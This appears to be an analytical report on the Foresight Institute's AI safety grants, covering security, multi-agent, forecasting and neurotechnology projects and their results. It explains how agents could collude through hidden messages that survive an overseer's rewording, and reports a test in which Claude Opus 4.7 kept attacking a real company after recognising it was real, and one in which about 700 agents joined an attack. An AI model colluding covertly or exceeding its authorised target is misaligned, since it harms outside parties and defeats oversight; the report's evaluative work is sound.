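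Foresight usually paid the whole grant at once. Every six months, grantees had to report how they had used the money and compare their progress with the agreed milestones. For large projects lasting several years, Foresight could pay in instalments, which gave it much more influence because it could withhold the next one if the team missed its milestones.

### Why Foresight excluded general alignment research

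The rules exclude "general AI alignment research", which most people in AI safety would expect such a programme to fund. They also exclude AI products for fields such as healthcare and education, and anything outside the four areas.

Foresight said it preferred to strengthen human abilities and build secure ways for people and AIs to cooperate because many funders already concentrate on aligning AI systems. This reasoning is compatible with valuing alignment research, since an extra grant could still do more good elsewhere. If other funders had already paid for the fifty best alignment proposals, another alignment grant would go to the fifty-first, while the same money could pay for the best proposal in a neglected field.

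Neglect is a good reason to fund a field only if the field is also promising, because other funders may have avoided it for good reasons. Foresight gives no figures on how much others were spending in its four areas, and the claim of neglect looks doubtful for at least one of them, automating research, because AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to do it. Foresight's best answer is probably that it asked for open-source tools, which companies have less reason to release.

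The line between what Foresight funds and what it excludes is also blurry. Under its rules, a plan to make a language model more honest through better training would probably be excluded as general alignment research, while a plan to train the same model on recordings of brain activity, so that it behaves more like a person, would qualify as neurotechnology. Both plans aim at alignment, so in practice the exclusion seems to apply more to particular methods than to alignment as a goal.

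### What outsiders can check

The 2024 filing lists eleven American organisations and the amount each received. Together they received 53% of the grant money. The rest went to unnamed recipients, with $596,000 going abroad and $93,500 to individuals in the United States.

Even the payments to named organisations are hard to match to projects. Nine of the eleven entries give only "research grant" as the purpose, including the largest, $145,419 to Empiriqal. Some recipients were probably hosting other people's projects. Ashgro, for example, received $59,200 from Foresight, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list shows Ashgro receiving money on behalf of many separate projects.

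Foresight's media policy allows it to publish a grantee's name and affiliation, a project summary and links to any results, though grantees can opt out of publicity. The policy doesn't list the grant amount among the details Foresight typically shares. Confidentiality is reasonable for some security research, since describing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, but there is less reason to keep the size of a grant private. Foresight's rules also don't require it to publish the twice-yearly reports, so outsiders generally can't compare what a team promised with what it delivered.

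The Long-Term Future Fund is more open than Foresight. It keeps a public database of its grants and explains some of them at length. Bergal estimated that 28% of the fund's grants from earlier in 2022 would have failed the higher standard it adopted at the end of that year. Foresight does not appear to have published anything comparable, so outsiders can't tell how its standards changed as the budget grew.

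An evaluation of the programme's impact would be more useful than any of these details, and Foresight had asked Manifund donors to fund one, along with other costs. In June 2026, nearly three years after the first grants, the "Transparency & Impact" section of its website had the tax filing and audit for 2024 and a form where people could describe whether Foresight's work had made a difference to them, but no evaluation of the grants.

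## Security and cryptography grants: projects and results

The security area covered much more than AI systems by the time the Foresight Institute published its detailed call for proposals. It also took in power grids and nuclear facilities, and tools for people who want to work together without trusting each other. A project could therefore secure AI, secure everything else against AI, or make cooperation safer. The call asked for four main kinds of work:

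- Automated discovery of software flaws. An AI tool reads a program's code, or feeds it strange inputs until something breaks, so that the owner can repair the flaw before an attacker finds it. Attacking a system in order to improve it is known as red-teaming.
- Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take some 585 years. A proof covers them all at once.
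- Privacy-preserving computation, such as the multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs discussed at the workshops. These methods already work, but Foresight wanted them to be fast enough for large AI models.
- Auditable compute, meaning hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running and keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. One way to protect the log is to put a fingerprint of each entry into the next one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link.

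The call's four examples of earlier grants are a study of what attacks cryptographic defences should withstand, a test of AI hacking ability, a training course, and a database of security incidents. None of them repairs infrastructure or proves a real system secure.

### Testing whether AI can hack

Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, produced the test of hacking ability. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (Ng, Anurin and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges support from a Foresight AI safety grant, which makes this one of the best-documented grants in the area.

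Most existing tests reused puzzles from hacking competitions. A model might have memorised the solutions, and a collection of puzzles doesn't show which parts of an attack the model can carry out. Ng and colleagues started instead from ATT&CK, a catalogue of more than 600 documented techniques grouped under 14 strategies. They wrote 15 new challenges, with at least one technique from every strategy. Each run has four steps:

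1. The software sets up an isolated practice environment, sometimes with a second machine for the model to reach.
2. The model receives its goal, which is to find a secret string of text.
3. It types commands into a terminal and reads the results until it finds the string or runs out of turns.
4. The software records what happened and resets the environment.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75% and GPT-4o scored 73%. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download and run without its developer's supervision, scored 69%. But the completion rate was 3% on one supposedly easy challenge, where the model only had to notice a password in a long list of old commands.

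An attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed if the attacker can repeat it. With a 3% success rate and 100 attempts, the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices them.

The benchmark covers roughly one technique in forty and leaves out the manipulation of people. A full run cost about $500, so the team couldn't repeat the tests often enough to get around refusals by OpenAI's o1 model. A refusal counts as a failure, so o1's score may understate its ability. Ng and colleagues expected their challenges to be "toy tasks" compared with real attacks, and didn't claim that the results would generalise.

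These scores are now out of date. In October 2025, *PACEbench* (2025) tested seven leading models and concluded that they didn't yet pose a general hacking threat. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found more than a thousand serious flaws in everyday software in under a month, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2026). Human reviewers had missed some of them for over twenty years. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

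GPT-4o could already mostly pass 3CB, so the test is of little use for assessing newer models. A survey from June 2026, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), still gives GPT-4o's 73% as the best result, which suggests that developers of newer models haven't been using 3CB much. More recent benchmarks use real software. In one of them, CyberGym, AI agents have found flaws that the software's maintainers had missed, according to *SecRespond* (2026).

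The design's isolated environment and its attempt to cover every stage of an attack have aged better. In a July 2026 case in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* listing, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company during a test but reached a real one with the same domain name. Across four runs, it carried on after recognising that the target was probably real. Isolating the test environment now protects outsiders as well as making results repeatable.

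### Counting attacks on AI systems

Harriet Farlow of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian company, asked how likely somebody is to attack an AI system. Foresight gave the project $50,000, according to *AI Security Likelihood Analysis*, a page from MINT, a research group that advised the project. Likelihood matters because it determines how much protection is worth buying. If an attack would cost a hospital $1 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, compared with $100,000 if the chance is 10%.

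Farlow and the researcher Tania Sadhani searched public databases of AI incidents, added detail to the security cases, and fitted statistical models to them. Their boldest conclusion is that cyber security will soon be a branch of AI security, a claim too broad for the 91 incidents they had to support. It appears in Black Hat MEA's *Harriet Farlow*, a conference page that credits Foresight's funding.

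They are also a weak basis for estimating likelihood, because nobody knows how many systems were exposed. If there were 10,000, the rate would be about 0.9%, but with 10 million it would be a thousand times lower. Companies also have reasons to hide successful attacks. Farlow and Sadhani announced in *How Likely Are AI Security Incidents?* that their final report was complete, but neither the podcast's summary nor the conference page gives a probability.

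The count also depends heavily on what qualifies as an incident. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, published in August 2026, draws on 7,714 records, of which 6,297 are labelled as security incidents. These come from databases of software flaws, and a flaw isn't an attack until somebody uses it, so Mileva didn't necessarily miss thousands of attacks. When the same analysis classified 46 incidents from a separate collection, only 26% of the label assignments matched.

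The work still matters because insurers and security teams need such estimates more than they did in 2024. But the data needs constant updating, and the original question was about people attacking AI, so it doesn't cover the Claude Opus 4.7 case, in which the AI was the intruder. Sadhani later gave a talk, *Can open-source data improve how we estimate AI Security Incident likelihood?*, on what had changed since the study and whether its findings apply to existential risks.

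Abhinav Singh's grant also concerned the security of AI systems in ordinary companies. Singh runs training for staff who use or protect language models. They learn the basics, practise on simulated attacks in a test application, and then build AI agents that help with security. The Foresight Institute wrote in a newsletter that participants rated one workshop 4.65 out of 5, but didn't say whether the grant paid for it. The rating measures whether people enjoyed the workshop. No figures can be found on whether their companies later had fewer successful attacks, which would be a better test of the training.

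### What a defence has to withstand

Florian Tramèr, who leads a security research group at ETH Zurich, set out to write threat models for cryptographic defences of AI, according to the Foresight Institute's *Security Technologies for Securing AI Systems*. A threat model states what an attacker knows, what the attacker can do, and what would count as success. Cryptographers write one before they call something secure. He expected to find new attacks that the designers of many existing schemes had probably overlooked because they lacked a threat model.

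One of its two examples was watermarking, which hides a signal in an AI's output so that people can recognise the output later. Suppose a company uses a secret key to divide possible words into two equal groups and makes its model favour one. An ordinary 200-word text would have about 100 words from the favoured group, while a marked text might have 140, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts.

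The watermark's security depends on the attacker. The watermark survives copying but may not survive rewriting. An attacker with unlimited access to the detector is harder to stop. Another might try to forge the watermark so that the company is blamed for text its model didn't generate. In a threat model, the designer states which of these attacks the watermark should resist.

The other case was adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model err, such as a road sign altered so that a car misreads it. A designer has to specify how large a change the defence must tolerate, because without a limit the attacker could replace the sign.

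In its call, Foresight credits the project with identifying overlooked vulnerabilities but names no paper. Foresight's *Florian Tramer* page contains only a biography, and no publication crediting the grant can be found. Attributing the group's other papers to Foresight would be a guess, because Tramèr has other funding. For example, Open Philanthropy's *ETH Zurich LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark* describes a $130,000 grant to test whether AI agents can defeat published defences.

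The approach has become more useful as attackers have improved. *Watermarks, Adversarial Defenses & Transferable Attacks*, which has no known link to Foresight, is an example. It treats each scheme as a game between two players with limited computing time, and finds that for almost every learning task, at least one of three things must exist: a watermark, a defence, or an attack that transfers between models. Such a result covers every player within the stated limits, so it still holds when a better model comes out.

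### Testing a hidden model with hidden questions

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with data without seeing it, has come closest to the 2024 workshop group's idea of testing a model without access to it. According to the project description on Foresight's page, the grant was meant to support OpenMined's work with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

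The workshop group had proposed secure multi-party computation. OpenMined uses secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that not even the computer's owner can look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organisations can use one:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
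2. The enclave creates a fresh key when it starts, and encrypts everything it holds in memory. Someone who inspected the memory would see only scrambled data.
3. The enclave takes a fingerprint of each layer of its software and signs a report listing them. Changing any layer would change its fingerprint.
4. The tester and the AI company each compare the report with the software they agreed on. Each also sends a random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
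5. The company sends in its model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The two sides can also black out parts of their code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list would include adding numbers but not opening a network connection.

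OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The enclave hardware slows computation by less than 5%, so speed is a much smaller problem than for multi-party computation.

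In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to an exam whose questions the student hasn't seen. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had processed, about subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

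The protection was weaker than "double-blind" suggests. An enclave guards against a dishonest cloud provider as long as the provider doesn't collude with the chip manufacturer. Here Google owned the model, supplied the cloud, and ran the service that checked the enclave's report. Some of Gemini's code was also proprietary, so AVERI couldn't confirm that all of it was harmless. AVERI knew about these weaknesses and accepted them. The arrangement protects well against questions leaking into training data by accident, but less convincingly against deliberate cheating by Google.

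*Double Blind Evals* has thirty authors, half of whom list Google as an affiliation. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't report how well Gemini did or describe any way to show that the tested model is the one customers use. The method also has to scale to the largest models, which need many chips working together. The timing of messages between those chips might reveal something about the model.

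Of the projects traceable to this area, OpenMined's best fits Foresight's idea of cooperation, because the two sides need to trust the chip manufacturers more than each other. It has also become more important because governments want to ask dangerous models questions that they can't safely show to anyone. But Foresight can claim only a small part of the credit. OpenMined thanks Coefficient Giving for supporting the work from early prototypes to the 2026 test, and names several other funders but not Foresight. Foresight's grant supported the partnership that led to the 2024 pilot, though neither organisation says the grant paid for the pilot itself.

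### Proofs, repairs and the missing results

AI has changed which parts of Foresight's call are urgent. AI companies now have models that automate the discovery of flaws, the first item in the call, on a scale that a $50,000 grant can't match. Repairing flaws is slower. If each of a thousand flaws took two working days to confirm and fix, one person would need about eight years, and users would still have to install the updates. A small funder could probably do more by paying for repairs to widely used free software, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

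Formal verification has also become more attractive, because it can rule out a whole class of flaws before anyone searches for them. *Governable AI* (2025) makes the same case for cryptography that Peterson and colleagues made for security proofs in 2017. But cryptography rests on mathematical assumptions that could be false. For example, nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, and a very capable AI might find a fast way to do it.

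*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, still recommends formal verification and better auditing protocols, although some of its authors work for companies that might profit from the advice.

Foresight has funded Kris Kowal, who develops object-capability software, and Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley. Both are listed as grantees on Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* page but not on its *Secure AI Grant* page, which appears to be older, so their grants are probably more recent. Neither page describes their projects, and no output can be traced to either grant. Kowal's project would be the most direct continuation of Miller's ideas about security. Song's results will be hard to credit to Foresight, because Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of $3.39 million over three years for a hacking benchmark that Song leads, according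 to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*.

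## Multi-agent safety and forecasting grants: projects and results

The Foresight Institute's multi-agent area funds work on getting AI agents to bargain well and honestly for the people they represent. Secure computers can't ensure this, though they can stop an agent from taking what doesn't belong to it. The institute wants AI that helps people negotiate and groups make decisions, agents that find and enforce Pareto-preferred deals, and ways to detect collusion and manipulation. It prefers prototypes that people can test in realistic settings over pure theory, and favours designs that protect weaker participants.

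### Agents that bargain for people

Suppose a tenant would pay up to $100 a month extra to keep a dog, and the landlord would accept the dog for an extra $40. Any amount in between would leave both better off, but neither wants to name a figure first. An AI mediator could receive both limits in confidence and pick a price between them at random, so that neither side could work out the other's limit.

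But both sides gain by exaggerating. If the landlord claims to need $80 and the tenant claims to be able to afford only $60, the mediator finds no deal, even though one existed. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side's limit is private, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. AI could still make negotiation easier, enough to bring about deals that nobody bothers to negotiate now, but it can't remove the incentive to exaggerate.

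Using an agent adds a principal-agent problem, which arises when the agent's aims differ from those of the person it acts for. The Foresight Institute listed such problems in its January 2025 call. If the company that built the tenant's agent earns a fee on every completed deal, the agent may quickly settle for $99. The tenant is still $1 better off, so the deal is Pareto-preferred. An agent can therefore meet the standard Foresight favours and still serve its principal badly. A useful test of these agents would have to measure how much of the possible gain each side gets.

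Foresight may have less competition in its multi-agent area than in its other areas. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI agents cooperate, excluded AI-facilitated negotiation and mediation from a 2026 call for proposals. It also excluded remedies that rely on one party controlling all the agents, a point on which the two funders agree. But none of the past projects Foresight lists in this area is a negotiation tool, and most are tests and simulations.

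### Looking for collusion

Chandler Smith's grant covered multi-agent security, steganography and AI control, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Chandler Smith* page. Smith was a research engineer at the Cooperative AI Foundation and is about to begin a doctorate at Oxford. The Foresight Institute describes two kinds of test under the grant. In one, agents try to collude through hidden messages, or to manipulate each other, while an overseer tries to stop them. The other measures how AI models plan and carry out exploitation in a negotiation.

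Steganography means hiding a message inside something ordinary. Two agents could agree that "Hi" stands for 0 and "Hello" for 1. Ten choices like this can convey any of 1,024 instructions, which is enough to fix a price. An overseer might have another program reword every message before passing it on. That would destroy a code based on wording, but not one based on content, such as which of two products an agent recommends.

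Neither Foresight nor the Oxford group links a paper or any results to Smith's grant. The subject has become more pressing since the grant. The evaluator METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company during a test in July 2026.

Another grant funded work on detecting collusion in large populations of agents from limited observations of their behaviour, without reading their messages. Suppose an observer suspects two bidding agents of avoiding each other in auctions. If each independently bids in half of all auctions, the chance that they never meet in 20 auctions is about 0.3%, which looks suspicious. But 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs, so nearly 1,600 innocent pairs would look equally suspicious. After 50 auctions, the expected number of innocent pairs that have never met falls below one. A detector of this kind may work well on agents that deal with each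 other constantly, but poorly on a conspiracy that needs to succeed only once.

Foresight has also funded Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis whose research includes game theory and security. Foresight's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* page lists him as a grantee but doesn't describe the project, and no paper crediting the grant can be found. Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford has published a review of open problems in multi-agent security, with a classification of possible threats. Foresight announced the review in a 2025 newsletter but didn't say whether it had funded the work.

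### Simulated worlds

Keenan Pepper's simulated worlds are for studying embedded agents, the researchers' term for agents that can affect their own workings. A chess program isn't embedded, because its moves don't change the program. An agent that can edit files might be embedded if one of those files contains the agent's instructions.

In the project description, Pepper argues that superintelligent AI will eventually become embedded whether people like it or not, because an agent with almost any goal would benefit from understanding its own situation and having some access to its own workings. This could be extremely dangerous if it first happened suddenly on the internet, so Pepper wants to study it first in small, mathematically simple environments. Pepper also writes that current frontier models are not embedded. This is less clear now that companies let AI agents run programs and change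 settings on real computers.

In *Environments for Empirical Embedded Agency Research @ IC Workshop*, Pepper suggested building the test world as a game in which agents do better by revealing their internal states to opponents. For example, an agent might win an opponent's trust by showing that it intends to keep a promise. *Gaming the Future* similarly describes agents that cooperate because they can read each other's code. A sandbox could show whether agents learn to display false states instead of their real ones. The talk is a proposal and reports no experiments.

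Foresight describes several other simulation projects, mostly by their aims:

- One develops game worlds with complicated social situations and trains agents in them. Foresight says these are for research on both safety and capabilities, so they might also speed up the technology that the programme wants to make safe.
- One applies active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to keep what it observes close to what it expects. The aim is to find out how agents with limited reasoning ability can cooperate better and shape their surroundings without disempowering others.
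- One works on safety tests based on biology, with several goals at once. An animal needs both food and water, and no amount of food makes up for having no water. An AI that maximises a single score has no such balance.
- One builds a computer model of many competing parties, to test AI scenarios and policy proposals.

### A game about AI races

Foresight also supported Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. It gave Jonas Emanuel Müller of Convergence Analysis a grant to maintain and improve a web application that makes the game easier to run. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is the best account of what happens in the game. The paper lists funding from the Long-Term Future Fund and a private donor, so Foresight can't claim its findings as results of the grant.

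The paper covers 43 games, totalling nearly 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Normally, four teams play as the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years.

1. Every team chooses two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and decides what AI research to do. It can keep these choices secret.
2. A facilitator works out the consequences of all the choices together, using dice and personal judgement.
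3. New AI products cause problems such as unemployment. If nobody deals with them, a shared stability score falls. It starts at 7 out of 10 and can be down to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.
4. A team that deploys the most advanced AI in the game rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. This AI can be an AGI or a set of AI services like the ones Drexler proposed.

The game often ended in a multipolar scenario, with several teams reaching the most advanced AI on the last turn. This made a bad ending more likely, because each team rolled separately for safety and a single unsafe system was enough to cause one. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, for example, two would both be safe 64% of the time and three would all be safe only 51% of the time.

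Those odds depend on the assumption that one unsafe AI is enough to ruin the outcome, however many safe ones there are. Foresight would dispute this, because it hopes the safe ones would contain the unsafe one. The game barely allows for containment, so it can't count as evidence against it. But it does show that Foresight has to establish that containment would work, because without it every additional developer adds another chance of disaster.

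The players' behaviour is more informative than the dice rolls. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves until the end of the game. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the deploying team the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. This is the Hobbesian trap that *Gaming the Future* illustrates with the example of a dam.

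Agreements to slow AI development or pursue it jointly were rare and fragile. When teams made one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research resources still cheated. Spying was common, and teams often lost their lead because a rival stole their model's weights or research secrets. These patterns support Foresight's emphasis on computer security and on agreements that people can check.

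Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that rival states need a guarantee of their autonomy after somebody builds the most advanced AI. Without one, a state may see a rival's success as a threat to its existence and attack first. They became more willing to accept China winning the race if such a guarantee protected Western states. This is similar to the argument in *Gaming the Future* that people with incompatible values can still agree on rules for leaving each other alone.

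Other lessons from the game fit Foresight's views less well. Teams coordinated best when governments took control of their companies, especially alongside international agreements. Pausing before AGI often prevented a catastrophe, although the facilitators considered this less realistic. They recommend that governments explore nationalisation early rather than improvise it in a crisis. Foresight would see a danger in giving a government that much power.

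These findings have serious limitations. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, and wrote the paper about it. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also built some of the main findings into the rules. For example, they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually fell behind.

The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, and many worked on AI or were training to. They tended to play China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. It's hard to know how well this reflects the real Chinese government. Even American players had difficulty switching between a Democratic and a Republican president, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

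Players also know that the game is about to end. A company that breaks a treaty on the last turn faces no later consequences, and nobody is hurt if its AI turns out to be unsafe. This may explain some of the recklessness, though a real company might also believe that its reputation won't matter after AGI.

A role-playing game can show how a plan might fail in ways the planners missed. For example, someone who proposes a treaty can watch an opponent look for loopholes. The game can also prepare people for events they would otherwise dismiss. The game's designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, and the real pace turned out closer to the game than to their own estimates. But the game can't show how likely any outcome is, because the facilitator's judgement and the choice of players affect every result. The computer model that Foresight funded could in principle do this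 better, because researchers can change a single assumption and run the model thousands of times. Its results would still be only as reliable as its assumptions about how governments and companies behave.

### Do AI forecasters learn from each other?

In the grant area it added in November 2024, the Foresight Institute asks for open-source research assistants and for systems that forecast technological change. The forecasting systems might estimate when AI will reach a dangerous ability or whether a government will pass a law.

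The clearest result in either area comes from forecasting. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), which lists Foresight as its funder, tested whether AI models forecast better after reading each other's reasoning. Teams of human forecasters often improve this way, and earlier research had found that debate helps language models with mathematics and logic.

The study used 202 yes-or-no questions from a spring 2025 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions covered subjects such as geopolitics, economics and technology, and their answers were already known. Each group had three AI forecasters. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one model. The forecasters first answered separately. Then each read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and gave a new forecast. The median of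 the three forecasts counted as the group's answer.

Schneider and Schramm also varied the background information. For each question, they had Gemini condense people's comments on Metaculus into three pieces. In some groups every forecaster saw all three pieces, and in others each saw a different one.

They measured accuracy by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.69.

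| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Different models improved by about 4% after deliberating, while copies of the same model got slightly worse. With shared information, this small improvement is like raising the typical probability given to the right answer from 60.6% to 61.8%.

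It may also be partly luck. Only the 0.020 improvement in the first row was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.017. Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests and didn't adjust for this. The simplest correction would require a value below 0.0125, which the result narrowly misses. They also compared each kind of group only with its own earlier forecasts, and never directly tested whether different models gained more than copies did. (They give the number of same-model groups as 606 per condition in one place, but their statistics and the total number of forecasts fit 202.)

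The first column shows that, before any deliberation, groups of different models were already ahead of groups of copies by 0.024 with shared information and 0.042 with divided information. Both gaps are larger than any group's gain from deliberating. Schneider and Schramm don't test this difference either, but it suggests that a user with a limited budget should get a second forecast from another company's model before having the models deliberate.

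This is the most direct evidence from Foresight's grants on whether many AIs can check one another. Suppose three AIs look for a trap in a contract, and each misses it 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if they are copies with the same blind spot, all three miss it 10% of the time. A world with a billion AI agents could therefore have very few independent checks if most of the agents ran on a handful of models. Foresight's multipolar scenario requires variety among the AIs as well as large numbers of them.

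The test reveals little about AIs that don't want to be checked. All three forecasters were supposed to find the right answer, and none had a reason to mislead the others. Checking another agent for fraud is harder, because the agent will try to hide it. A natural next experiment would have one member of each group argue for a false answer, to see whether the others notice or are persuaded. That would connect Schneider's work with Smith's tests of manipulation. Foresight Institute's 2026 *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* asks for mutual monitoring among agents, and warns that systems which make cooperation easier can also make collusion easier.

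The experiment also left open one of its main questions, whether deliberation helps most when each forecaster knows something different. Schneider and Schramm expected that it would, since the group could then pool its knowledge. But the extra information didn't clearly help anyone. For different models, having all three pieces lowered log loss by 0.038 compared with having none, which could easily be chance. Since forecasters can't gain much by sharing facts that aren't useful, the result neither supports nor undermines the idea in *Gaming the Future* that exchange makes civilisation more intelligent by combining what its members know.

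A longer discussion might also work better, since the models had only one chance to revise their forecasts. Still, Schneider and Schramm call deliberation an incremental improvement at best, and think the underlying models' ability probably matters most.

### How good AI forecasters have become

Forecasting results since then support that view. When Schneider and Schramm wrote their paper, the best human forecasters still had a clear lead over AI in Metaculus's tournaments. In spring 2025, the season their questions came from, a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question on Metaculus's scale. By summer 2026 the professionals' lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). In September 2026, AI systems finished first and second in the Metaculus Cup, which is also open to people, AFP reported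 the following month.

In early 2025, the Foresight Institute announced a grant to Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus for an open-source forecasting bot with AI research tools. The bot was meant to increase the number and accuracy of forecasts, support human reasoning, and give other developers something to build on. There is no evidence of how much the project contributed to the general progress of AI forecasters, most of which probably came from better models.

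An open bot is still useful even if it isn't the reason forecasts improved. A small charity that can't hire ten professional forecasters for every decision can run a free program on hundreds of questions. The charity can also inspect how the program reached an answer, which matters if the question is about the company that supplies the model.

It is less clear how far this ability extends to the questions Foresight cares about most. Forecasters have a track record on tournament questions, which usually get an answer within months, but not on what happens after AGI. A bot that is excellent at predicting elections may be no better than anyone else at predicting that. Forecasts could help more with nearer-term questions, such as whether a company will release a model before it finishes testing it.

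### Automating safety research

Lovkush Agarwal's grant paid for more computing power at AI Safety Camp, a programme where people work together on AI safety projects. Agarwal wanted to automate parts of the research process, including coming up with ideas, improving them, and writing code. The project was also meant to study how researchers already use AI tools and what gets in their way. Including this study was sensible, because a tool that writes code quickly won't help a researcher whose main difficulty is choosing a good experiment.

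The quality of the automated work is also hard to judge. A bad research idea is harder to spot than a program that crashes, because it can look convincing for months. If one model proposes the idea, writes the code and reviews the results, Schneider and Schramm's experiment suggests that the review may add very little. Having another developer's model review the results would be an easy precaution.

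## Neurotechnology grants: the case for brain emulation and what was funded

Most projects in Foresight's other grant areas try to secure, test or supervise the AI systems that companies build. The neurotechnology area funds research on two alternatives. One is to base AI on the human brain, in the hope that it will share human values. The other is to make people more capable, so that they can keep up with AI.

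### The argument for copying a mind

At a Foresight workshop in May 2024, Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued that a successful whole brain emulation would have the same values as a biological human, so nobody would need to specify them, as Rao reports in *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024). This would avoid a hard part of alignment. A programmer who asks a colleague to get a program through its tests doesn't have to add that deleting the tests is cheating, and an emulation of the colleague would know this too. (Some colleagues would cheat anyway, so a lot depends on whom researchers copy.)

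Full emulation is a long way off, so Foresight also supports lo-fi emulation, which imitates a mind more cheaply by training a model on behaviour or partial brain data. Its early example was a model of a laboratory mouse trained on video of the animal's whole life, without brain data.

Finally, Foresight hopes to speed up this research enough for human-like software to exist before unaligned AGI does, an example of differential technology development. Emulated researchers could then work on AI safety or keep human minds competitive with AI.

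There is less reason to expect human values from a lo-fi emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one.

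A lo-fi model trained only on a person's behaviour would be a simulation in this sense. It might act kindly in every situation its training data covered but unpredictably in others, and AGI would create many situations that nobody has data on.

### Brain interfaces and AI trained on brain data

A brain-computer interface connects a person's nervous system directly to a machine. Foresight Institute's *2025 BCI WBE AGI Workshop* (2025) page presents neurotechnology partly as a way for people to collaborate or compete better with AI. Someone with a fast connection might notice a system's mistakes sooner, and people with greater abilities might have a better chance of solving alignment. Foresight has funded a review of whether interfaces could, within five years, help people oversee AI in real time.

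A faster connection doesn't make a person think faster, so a supervisor still can't judge every action of an AI system that takes a thousand a second. Jan Kirchner of OpenAI told the 2024 workshop that people might remain at risk even with direct connections to AI. Other participants pointed out that smarter people could also build unsafe AGI sooner.

Workshop participants also estimated that gene editing embryos to increase intelligence could produce a baby in less than five years, for $10–100 million. But the baby would need about twenty more years to become a researcher, which makes this one of the slower options.

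Researchers can train AI on neural data without surgery or a complete brain scan. They could record people's brain activity during reading, give the same sentences to a language model, and adjust the model so that its internal activity resembled the recordings more closely while it kept its other abilities. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) includes this among several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. Patrick Mineault told the workshop that about a million hours of neural recordings might be equivalent to a trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models learn from. That is roughly 280 tokens per second of recording.

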